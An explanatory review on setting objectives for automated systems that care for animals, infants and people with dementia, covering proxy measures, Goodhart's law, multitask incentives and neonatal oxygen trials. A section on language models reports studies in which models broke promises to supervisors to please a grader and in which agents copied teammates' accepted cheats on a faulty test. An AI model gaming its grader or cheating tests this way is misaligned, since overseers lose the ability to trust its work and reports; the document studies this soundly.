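# Specifying objectives for AI systems that care for infants, people with dementia and animals

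## Why an objective is hard to set when the being cannot report

An automated system needs an objective, a quantity or rule by which it chooses its actions and people judge them. Healthy adults served by such a system can help set its objective and complain when it is wrong. Newborn babies, people with advanced dementia and animals can do this only in part or not at all. Yet automated systems already adjust the oxygen that some premature babies breathe and the air in barns that hold tens of thousands of chickens. The designers of these systems care, or ought to care, about welfare, meaning how well life is going for the being itself. No instrument can measure welfare directly, so they have to aim at a stand-in measure, which the technical literature calls a proxy. This can be an input measure, which records what carers provide, such as space, staffing or drugs, or an outcome measure, which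 records something about the being itself, such as injuries, behaviour or death.

### What should a barn controller maximise?

*A Narrative Review on Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* (Dhungana, Paneru and colleagues, 2026) describes poultry houses where sensors for temperature, humidity and gases control the fans, heaters, feeders and drinkers without human intervention. In one experimental system, a robot disinfects the house when sensors in the litter, the bedding on the floor, show a need for cleaning. If a single controller managed ventilation, litter and feed, it would need a score to maximise.

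One candidate objective from the poultry industry is feed conversion, the weight of feed that goes into each kilogram of bird. In *Estimating action plans for smart poultry houses*, Klotz, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) compute it as the feed eaten so far, divided by the number of living birds times their mean weight. Lower is better, and in their example a ratio 0.1 too high means 3.5 extra tonnes of feed in a house of 35,000 birds. They trained a neural network on the daily climate settings that human specialists had chosen for past flocks, then improved the settings with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines good solutions. The estimated ratio after 40 days was 1.561, compared with 1.640 for the best specialist. Klotz and colleagues treat good feed conversion as a consequence of good welfare, reasoning that birds in thermal comfort grow efficiently.

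Feed conversion partly reflects whether birds are cold, since a chilled bird burns feed to keep warm, but it misses other harms. A chick that dies in its first days has eaten so little that its death barely changes the ratio, and a lame bird that still reaches the feeder counts the same as a sound bird of equal weight and appetite. Scoring by production is still widespread. *Climate-smart precision poultry farming* (Ngongolo and Abass, 2026) reviews AI climate control and reports its benefits largely as feed conversion and daily weight gain, though it also mentions fewer stress-related behaviours. *Technical and economic performance favours fully automated climate control* (Trentin, Talamini and colleagues) uses both production figures, among other measures, to compare 20,443 Brazilian flocks.

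A more explicit objective comes from Amiri (2026), in *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy*, who designed a controller for a barn of 120 beef cattle and ran it in simulation. Every five minutes it predicts the effect of several possible settings and picks the one with the lowest cost, where

cost = a × discomfort + b × energy + c × safety risk + d × conflict between devices − e × biological benefit.

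The last term uses a growth model whose outputs include weight gain, feed intake and heat production. Comfort does have its own term, but the weights a to e are a problem because they set how much discomfort the controller allows to save a unit of energy. A designer chooses these weights, and the cattle cannot object to them.

### From input to record

A carer or controller provides an input to improve the being's state, that state may produce visible signs, and a person or sensor records the signs as a measure. An input objective relies on the assumption that the input improves the being's state. An outcome objective can be set without knowing how the input works, but it relies on the state producing visible signs and on somebody or some sensor recording them correctly.

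The first link can fail on an ordinary farm. In *Levels of two pollutant gases, temperature, and relative humidity* (Heck, Rauch and colleagues, 2026), the computer in a German chicken barn raised ventilation by 5% whenever carbon dioxide passed 3,000 parts per million or, late in the birds' lives, whenever ammonia passed 20 parts per million. Over five flocks, gas levels did not differ significantly from those in a second barn that kept its old settings, probably because the increase was too small. A controller scored on how much ventilation it delivered would have done well, even though the birds breathed much the same air. Conditions can also vary within a barn. On a single sampling day, the litter in one barn was 63% water under the drinkers and 24% under the feeders.

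*Developing effective welfare measures for cattle* (Knierim, Winckler and colleagues, 2021) gives sunken eyes in calves as an example of the link between an animal's state and its visible signs. Sunken eyes mark extreme dehydration, when the calf urgently needs fluids. Calves that have only waited too long at scarce water points are also thirsty, but their eyes look normal.

Recording the signs can then lose some of the information they carried. Heck and colleagues graded foot lesions from 0 to 4, but because some grades were rare, they reduced the scale to "lesion" or "no lesion" for their analysis. That is reasonable for statistics, but a controller scored this way would get no credit for turning a deep wound into a scratch.

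### What a report would supply

Adults can correct many of these failures by talking to each other. A hospital patient who is cold asks for a blanket, and the mistake lasts a few minutes. In *Assessing Animal Welfare at the Farm and Group Level*, Fraser (2003) tells an invented story about a boy who wants the best for his pet frog, so he tucks it into his own warm, dry bed with a handful of peppermints. The boy is kind and attentive, but the frog cannot tell him that he is wrong. A similar mistake occurs in real poultry houses. Klotz and colleagues list setting humidity by what feels right to a person among the errors of human specialists.

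A person's report of how they feel also carries authority. If a patient says her pain is worse, a nurse who saw no grimace does not overrule her. People misremember, and some understate, but their word on how they feel now is the standard for checking outward signs. When a being cannot report, only the signs are left, and they may or may not agree with one another.

Human ratings do not replace a report from the being itself. Many AI systems learn their objective from people who compare outputs and mark the better one. Users who rate answers to their own questions have some authority about what they wanted, but a farmer who rates a barn or a nurse who rates a baby's comfort is an onlooker. Adding more onlookers averages out errors that differ between them but not errors they share. If they all believed that frogs like warm beds, more ratings would not correct the mistake. The system of Klotz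 and colleagues has this limit because it learns from the plans of specialists who judged their flocks by watching, listening and smelling the air. The birds themselves contribute to the score only through what they ate and what they weighed.

However, some beings can report more than others. A newborn has no words and no earlier opinions to consult. Someone with moderate dementia may reliably say that a hip hurts now but not whether it hurt last night, and may have expressed wishes before the illness. A hen cannot answer a question but can walk away from a wet patch of litter. How much an objective must rely on observers depends on how much the being can convey.

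### Three views of what it is to fare well

Even if we could read the being's state perfectly, people could still disagree about which parts of it matter. Fraser finds three views on this in the public debate over farm animals, and scientists divided along the same lines.

On the first view, an animal fares well if it functions well biologically, meaning that it is healthy, grows and reproduces. Doctors often judge how well human patients are doing in the same way, by their survival, growth and freedom from disability.

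On the second view, welfare depends only on feelings, so pain and fear make a life worse and contentment makes it better. The corresponding philosophical theory of human welfare is hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On this view, a painful blood test reduces a baby's welfare even if it does not affect the baby's later health.

On the third view, an animal's welfare depends on whether it can live a reasonably natural life, in which a pig can root in the soil and a cow can walk about. The nearest idea about human welfare is Aristotle's, that people flourish by using their characteristic capacities. Aristotle's idea would favour letting a person with dementia go for a walk or make the tea, at some risk of a fall. Philosophers add the theory that life goes well when people get what they want, which has no exact match on Fraser's list.

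These differences change the conclusions people reach. In 1997 a European Union scientific committee reviewed the evidence on gestation stalls, in which pregnant sows cannot walk or turn around, and found serious welfare problems even in the best stalls. The EU then banned them from 2013. In 2001 a group of Australian scientists reviewed much the same literature and concluded that stalls can meet the welfare requirements of pigs. Fraser attributes the disagreement to the criteria each group used. The Australians assumed that any real threat to welfare would show up in growth, reproduction, injury or health. The Europeans also counted frustration and the inability to explore or root as harms in themselves. Each conclusion follows fairly well from its premises, and more data of the same kind would not have resolved the disagreement.

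A designer who picks feed conversion has therefore adopted the first view, perhaps without noticing. Fraser points out that even objective scoring depends on values, because people choose which variables to measure. Values also matter when animals' interests conflict. For example, group housing gives every sow company, but a few may suffer badly from aggression. Using a barn-wide average favours the majority without anyone having argued for that choice.

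### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a measure reflects the state it is meant to reflect. Knierim and colleagues discuss a test of cattle's fear of people, in which an observer walks up to an animal and notes how close it lets them come. Some evidence supports the test, since calves that had received positive contact from people let them come closer than calves that had received negative contact. But lame cows also let people come close, probably because moving away hurts, so on a farm with many lame cows, observers would mistake pain for trust.

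Knierim and colleagues note that there is no reference value for welfare. Researchers therefore cannot check a measure of it the way a chemist checks an assay against a sample of known composition. They can compare a new measure with one they already accept, or test whether it responds to a treatment that should help or harm. If neither works, they rely on agreement among experts, so the judgment again depends on observers.

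Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different observers, agree. Heck and colleagues had five assessors score the same 100 chickens. On an index where 1 means complete agreement, they reached 0.92 for foot lesions and 0.60 for gait, the way a bird walks. Knierim and colleagues suggest aiming above 0.6 on indices of this type, so gait is borderline. Yet gait probably reflects what the animal feels more closely than foot lesions do. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its *Statement on the use of animal-based measures to assess the welfare* (2012), describes gait scoring as a measure of pain in walking. A feed scale is more reliable than either measure, which may partly explain the appeal of feed conversion, but this reliability does not make feed conversion a more valid measure of welfare.

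### Inputs and outcomes in medicine and farming

Medicine has standard terms for the choice between inputs and outcomes, and farming has parallel ones. The medical terms come from a 1966 paper by the physician Avedis Donabedian, reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, which divides the quality of care into structure, process and outcome. In the definitions that *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* quotes, structure means the conditions of care, such as buildings and staff; process means the activities of care, such as diagnosis and treatment; and outcomes are the changes in people that result. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* states the assumption that good structures should promote good processes, which should lead to better outcomes.

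| Kind of measure | Donabedian's term | EFSA's term | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Structure | Resource-based | Nurses on a ward; space per animal |
| Input | Process | Management-based | Timely treatment; pain relief at castration |
| Outcome | Outcome | Animal-based | Deaths, quality of life; lesions, lameness |

In a 1988 article quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Donabedian observed that outcomes reflect every contribution to care, including the patient's own. He saw this as a strength, but also as the reason outcomes do not show what went wrong. A barn controller would have the same problem. A rise in foot lesions is a good reason to change something, but it does not show whether the litter, the air or the feed is the cause.

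According to *The Use of the General Animal-Based Measures Codified Terms* (Brscic, Contiero and colleagues, 2021), the farm welfare schemes of the 1990s mainly checked resources and management and inferred the animals' welfare from them. Researchers then began to assess the animals themselves. They argued that an animal's condition shows the combined effect of everything done to it, and that a single checklist of resources does not suit both a herd at pasture and a herd in an indoor barn. In the standard example, an inspector times how long a dairy cow takes to lie down instead of measuring the size and softness of the lying stalls.

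EFSA shares this preference and calls animal-based measures the most appropriate indicators of welfare. However, it counts feed conversion among them, so a controller that pursues feed conversion is already pursuing an outcome, and the weaknesses described above remain. EFSA also accepts that inputs are often easier to record and more stable over time, and that a few have such well-documented effects that they can be used in place of the animal's response. Its example is the provision of water, which correlates well with thirst. The input can be the better measure here, because counting the water points may reveal a problem that no inspector would find by looking at the calves' eyes.

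Such cases seem to be uncommon. EFSA mainly cautions that more information is needed about the direction and strength of the links between inputs and animal-based measures. One cause can have several effects, and causes can combine. For example, a lame cow competes poorly at the feed trough, which raises her risk of metabolic disease. She also lies down for longer, which raises her risk of an udder infection if the bedding is dirty.

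The results from Heck and colleagues are also inconsistent. Each extra part per million of ammonia, averaged over a flock's life, was associated with a 15% higher risk of hock burn, a skin lesion on the leg. Yet flocks with more readings above 20 parts per million had fewer lesions on the left foot, although the paper's conclusion lists foot lesions among the risks that rise with ammonia. An extra 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide was associated with about a fifth fewer foot lesions and with birds 186 grams heavier. The data come from only two farms, which used different litter. More than half of the feet examined on one farm had lesions, compared with about one in six on the other, so differences between the farms may explain much of the pattern. A controller that learned from these records alone could let carbon dioxide build up in order to reduce foot lesions.

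EFSA advised monitoring both inputs, to reduce the risk of poor welfare, and animal-based measures, to find out how the animals are faring.

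## What happens when a stand-in measure is optimised

EFSA recommends monitoring foot lesions, and an inspector who does this has little effect on how lesions relate to welfare. A controller that tries to minimise lesions may change that relation, because it searches for any action that improves the reading, and some of those actions will do so without improving welfare. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

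The remedy depends on why the relation between the measure and the goal breaks down, which Goodhart's law does not explain. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four ways for the link to break

The mildest form is regressional Goodhart, the selection of lucky errors. Suppose a measure equals welfare plus random noise. Choosing the barn settings with the highest reading selects partly for welfare and partly for noise, so the chosen settings will usually turn out worse than they looked. If welfare and noise both follow normal distributions and vary equally, a setting that reads two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. The climate plans of Klotz and colleagues probably have this problem. Their genetic algorithm kept the settings with the best estimated feed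 conversion, and a favourable error in the neural network's estimate counted as much as a real gain.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that this form of the problem, in which the measure is the goal plus some error, is the easiest to overcome. A designer who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high readings accordingly, though this works less well if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, however, the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative among the top readings. As a rough illustration, if the humidity probes in barns are usually accurate but sometimes stick at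 a perfect value, more of the very best readings may come from broken probes than from dry barns.

Failure outside the observed range, or extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimisation pushes conditions beyond those in the data. A controller that followed the trend in Heck and colleagues' records by letting carbon dioxide build up would soon ventilate less than either farm ever had, and the gas kills at high enough concentrations. This failure is hard to anticipate because the measure may have been accurate for every flock on record.

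Broken causation, or causal Goodhart, can occur without extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two student tests whose results correlate. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the correlation will probably fall, because the teacher has changed one of its causes. Similarly, suppose that lame birds visit the feeder less often than sound ones, so that visits track leg health. A controller that maximises visits could leave the birds hungrier between feeds, which would increase visits without improving their legs.

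Deliberate gaming, or adversarial Goodhart, happens when someone else manipulates the measure for their own ends. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras after the authorities offered a reward for dead ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a newspaper report of a real case, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. In care, those with a reason to game a measure include the staff who fill in the charts and the firms whose income depends on those charts. A learning system can also raise its score by interfering with a sensor, even if nobody intended it to.

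### Litter, legs and the multitask model

Even an error-free measure can do harm if it covers only part of what matters. Suppose a barn controller divides ten units of effort between litter (x) and leg health (y), and welfare is √x + √y, so each extra unit of effort on either does less good than the one before. The controller starts at x = 3 and y = 7, then maximises √x alone.

| Effort on litter (x) | Effort on legs (y) | Score (√x) | Welfare (√x + √y) |
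|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

When the controller ends at x = 10, its score has risen by 83% and welfare has fallen by 28%. Welfare improved at first, because the litter had been getting less than its best share, and did not fall below its starting level until after x = 7. Someone who tested the controller only briefly would have concluded that it worked.

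A floor on the effort spent on legs prevents most of the damage. If the controller has to keep at least 4 units of effort on legs, it stops at x = 6, where welfare is 4.45, close to the maximum of 4.47. The designer doesn't need to know where the maximum is, because any floor between 3 and 7 leaves welfare higher than it was at the start. Effort is an input, so the designer can count it even if nobody can score leg health. The floor works only if the effort does the legs some good.

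Holmstrom and Milgrom studied the same problem with a worker in place of the controller. An employer values several tasks but can measure only some of them, often with error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, the worker puts each further hour wherever it pays best. A higher rate for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. With one measurable and one unmeasurable task, the best rate for the measurable one is proportional to

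B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction comes from the worker's costs and is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the displacement is one for one and the two tasks are equally valuable, the best rate is zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. For example, if keeping litter dry made it easier to keep legs healthy, scoring the litter would be a much better idea than it is in the table.

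The best-known result in Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper on multitask contracts concerns a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that unmeasured attention, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage and no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. The result assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will follow instructions about how to divide it. This assumption fails for a controller that maximises a score, because removing the score leaves it no basis for choosing one action over another. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is a fixed rule, such as a ventilation schedule, which the controller follows without maximising anything.

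Employers have other tools that apply more directly to machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that employers often use them where performance is hard to assess. A required minimum is one such constraint. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and give the remaining tasks to somebody else. In the barn, a controller could minimise the cost of keeping the litter dry, while a stockman looks after the birds' legs. The stockman would have separate hours for this, which the controller could not reassign.

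### Why correlation across farms is not enough

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, explains why correlation with welfare can be the wrong basis for choosing a measure. Baker shows that contracts based on something other than the employer's real objective generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the worker does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure and the objective each respond to what the worker does. A good measure moves in the same direction as the objective after each action.

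How closely a stand-in measure correlates with the real goal may not show whether optimising the measure will advance that goal. Well-run barns might have both dry litter and sound legs, so that litter predicted leg health almost perfectly across a hundred farms. Shifting effort from leg health to litter would still improve the litter and harm the legs. Conversely, a measure of heat stress may vary far more with the weather than with the controller's actions, and so correlate poorly with the quality of its decisions, yet optimising it could still lead to better decisions. Comparing farms as they are cannot show what optimising a measure will do. Researchers have to change how a farm runs and record what happens to both the measure and the goal.

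### When is a stand-in safe to optimise?

The square roots in the barn example are arbitrary, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result for a broad class of cases that does not depend on them. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses up a limited resource. If the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still move some of the resource from an omitted attribute to one in its objective.

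Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. The world must become impossible or undesirable if pushed far enough in any direction, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The barn example does not meet the second condition, since effort on legs cannot go below zero and welfare never falls below 3.16. Real leg health also has a lower limit, but a bird at that limit cannot stand.

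They offer two remedies. One is to make the robot hold all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This requires the designer to know what was left out, or to limit the robot's effect on the world in general, which they concede is difficult. The other is to keep changing the objective to include the attributes that matter most at the moment. At x = 3 an extra unit of effort is worth about 0.29 on litter and 0.19 on legs, so scoring the litter is correct at first. At x = 5 the two are equal, and the designer should stop the controller. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) reaches a similar position from economics, where parties who cannot foresee everything sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate. An annual renegotiation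 would be too slow for chickens that live about six weeks.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in unhackable if no change of policy (the rule for what the system does in each situation) can raise the stand-in's expected value while lowering that of the true goal. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean. Roughly, a designer can leave things out only if all of them together matter no more than any single thing that remains in the score.

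Even this much freedom disappears if the robot can choose its policy at random. Suppose that a score and welfare never conflict and that neither is constant. Some policy is then best on both, and some policy is worst on both. Suppose the robot follows the best one with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, this mixture passes through every possible level of welfare and of the score. For any other policy, one value of p matches its welfare and one value matches its score. If these values differed, a mixture with p between them would do better than the policy on one measure and worse on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the score ranks all policies exactly as welfare does. Skalse and colleagues show that the same holds for systems that cannot mix policies in this way, and even among only those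 policies that already score close to the maximum.

The result covers every possible policy, including ones that no search would ever find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score will not necessarily be hacked. They also prove that for any finite list of policies that do not all have the same effect, there is an unhackable score that does not simply copy the true ranking. Restricting what a controller can do may therefore be easier than perfecting its objective. In the barn, for example, the litter score would rank the options correctly if the controller could choose only between x = 3, x = 4 and x = 5.

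### Staying close to existing practice

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a stand-in because it works under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. They require only that the stand-in correlate positively with the true goal in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising the stand-in and getting a worse true result than the base policy gave. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journeys as long as people drive normally. A system that maximised average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. A barn-wide average could likewise improve while the weakest birds got worse.

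Their main theorem limits how badly things can go:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [stand-in gain − √((1 − r²) × D)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations relative to the base policy, and r is the correlation. D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows as the new policy spends more time in situations that were rare under the base policy. With r = 0.8, a stand-in gain of 1 and D = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The theorem also assumes the new policy never does anything the base policy would never have done. Laidlaw and colleagues turn the formula into a training method that rewards the stand-in and penalises divergence.

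The researchers tested the method on several tasks, including one in which the system cares for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes by administering insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the stand-in prioritises saving money on insulin.

| Policy | True reward (thousands; higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
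| Optimises the stand-in with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Penalty for unusual actions | −74.8 |
| Penalty for unusual situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The difference between the two penalties matters in any continuous care. If a system gives slightly less insulin each time, each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual actions barely changes in response, so the drift goes largely unpenalised. The system improved on the base policy when the penalty also accounted for the patient's resulting states. However, the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because the simulator computes the true reward.

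### Learned scores and language models

Early measurements of this effect in language models came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Asking people for enough ratings would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised against the smaller ones, the gold score first rose and then fell. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

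R = d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. Welfare in the barn example behaves in the same way, with a peak after two units of effort have moved and a return to the start after four. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on choices among up to 1,000 answers and then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

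Ordinary lucky errors cannot explain why the true score fell, because they would only slow its growth. More data and larger reward models helped. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues later compared penalties in a similar setup. The original model scored 16.4 on their stand-in for human judgment, and optimising it without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. With the usual penalty the score reached 16.8, and with their own penalty 16.9, a small difference given the spread between runs.

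More recent language models can also learn about the grader, the process that scores their answers, and act on what they learn. This is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do the job, as long as the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

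Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward. The trend appeared on only some tasks, and these were not the versions the public used. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Adding more training examples may not fix this, since a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full marks on them.

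Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that the same model can cheat far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted than when working alone. In 17 experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated, possibly because the record also showed them a method that worked.

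A warning from an honest teammate in the group chat worked better, cutting the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, a second warning almost eliminated cheating. But when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

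Other researchers try to correct the score or the training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that is optimal for a faulty reward function repaired with feedback does at least as well on the true goal as a reference policy. Højmark and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is not disobedience. They regard this as a partial remedy because it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

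### What carries over to barns and wards

The results on omitted attributes carry over most directly. They require a limited budget and a search for a higher score, but not an intelligent system or one that knows it is being graded. A spreadsheet that allocates nurses' hours could deprive an unscored task of resources, just as the barn controller did. How much harm this does depends on what the system can change. The computer in the barn that Heck and colleagues studied could only raise ventilation by 5% at fixed thresholds, which left little room for harm or improvement. A controller that learns its own settings for air, litter and feed has many more ways to raise its score without improving welfare.

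The experiments had access to the true score, which care systems lack. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model, and the method of Laidlaw and colleagues needs an estimate of r, the correlation with the true goal. Nobody can calculate that correlation for a hen or a newborn baby, because there is no reference value for welfare. Repairs based on feedback have a similar limit, because the feedback would come from onlookers. Designers can use a held-out measure to decide when to stop optimising, but this measure is also a stand-in. If they try fifty versions of a controller and keep the one with the best held-out result, they are again selecting partly for luck.

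Care usually has a base policy, which is what nurses and farmers already do. Keeping a new system close to that policy seems sensible where the existing care is good, but it also preserves whatever is wrong with that care. If every farm in the records keeps its birds on wet litter, a strong penalty for unusual states will make the controller less likely to dry the litter.

The findings on language models are the least certain to apply, since a thermostat cannot form expectations about its grader or copy a cheat from another system. These findings would become relevant if a company used language-model agents to run many barns or wards and let them read one another's logs. In that case, Vaid's results suggest testing the agents together and removing cheats from the shared record, since many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

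## Automated oxygen control for premature babies

In neonatal intensive care, some ventilators already adjust a baby's oxygen automatically. Their task is much narrower than a barn controller's, because they change only one input, the share of oxygen in the gas the baby breathes, to keep one reading within limits. Researchers have run large randomised trials of both the limits and the controller and recorded which babies died or fell ill, so we can check whether keeping the reading within limits more of the time helped the babies.

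### The control loop

A pulse oximeter shines light of two wavelengths through the skin. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs each wavelength differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. The device uses this difference to estimate saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Almudares, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the estimate is usually within two percentage points of a measurement on arterial blood, but may be less accurate when saturation is low or little blood reaches the skin.

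In the control loop described in *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room* (Viaroli, Cheung and colleagues, 2018), an algorithm uses the baby's oxygen saturation to determine when, how often and by how much to change the oxygen, and a gas delivery device makes the change. Clinicians set the target range for saturation, and researchers usually judge the controller by the percentage of time the baby's saturation stays within it. Saturation is an intermediate measure between the treatment and final outcomes such as survival or eyesight.

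Keeping a very premature baby's oxygen saturation in range by hand is hard. These babies breathe irregularly, so saturation can drop within seconds, and a nurse who raises the oxygen has to lower it again once the baby recovers. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* (König, Stauch and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that such babies may be in range only about 30% of the time.

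Both too much and too little oxygen can harm premature babies. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* (Zhou, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains how excess oxygen damages the eye. In the womb, low oxygen sustains the signals that make blood vessels grow across the retina. After a premature birth, higher oxygen suppresses those signals and growth slows. Weeks later the retina needs more oxygen than its sparse vessels can deliver, the signals surge, and new vessels grow in disorder. This disease, retinopathy of prematurity, is a leading cause of childhood blindness. Excess oxygen may also injure the lungs. König and colleagues cite studies linking episodes of low oxygen saturation, particularly those longer than a minute, to later death and impaired development.

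### Choosing the target range

Hospitals first tried to solve this problem in the 1960s by giving babies no more than 50% oxygen, after trials in the 1950s showed that unrestricted oxygen increased retinopathy. *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (SUPPORT Study Group, 2010) cites an estimate that this practice caused 16 deaths for every case of blindness it prevented. The limit did not depend on how much oxygen reached a baby's blood, so it was presumably most dangerous for the babies with the sickest lungs.

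Pulse oximeters let hospitals target a blood oxygen level instead, and comparisons between hospitals seemed to favour low targets. In one comparison of five units, 27% of babies needed treatment for severe retinopathy where staff aimed for 88–98% oxygen saturation, compared with 6% where they aimed for 70–90%. Rates of death and cerebral palsy did not differ significantly. However, units with different targets may also differ in other ways that affect these outcomes.

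Five randomised trials then compared a target of 85–89% with one of 91–95% in babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy. The researchers altered the oximeters so that staff would not know which target a baby had. Nurses aimed for a displayed 88–92% in every baby, but a display of 90% meant a true saturation of 87% in one group and 93% in the other.

| Trials | Babies | Deaths, lower v higher range | Eye disease, lower v higher range |
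|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT (United States) | 1,316 | 19.9% v 16.2% | 8.6% v 17.9% |
| BOOST II (UK, Australia, New Zealand) | 2,448 | 19.2% v 16.6% | 10.6% v 13.5% |
| All five trials pooled | 4,965 | 19.9% v 17.1% | 10.9% v 14.9% |

The eye disease figures in the table are for severe retinopathy among survivors in the SUPPORT row and treated retinopathy in the other rows. The pooled figures come from *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018), which also found more cases of severe necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys bowel tissue, in the lower oxygen range (9.2% against 6.9%). Rates of severe visual impairment were about the same in both ranges, probably because treatment for retinopathy usually works.

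If doctors had scored the two ranges on eye disease alone, they would have picked the one with more deaths. Deaths can even improve such a score. Zhou and colleagues note that retinopathy serious enough to treat typically develops 36 to 37 weeks after the start of the pregnancy, so a baby who dies earlier never counts as a case.

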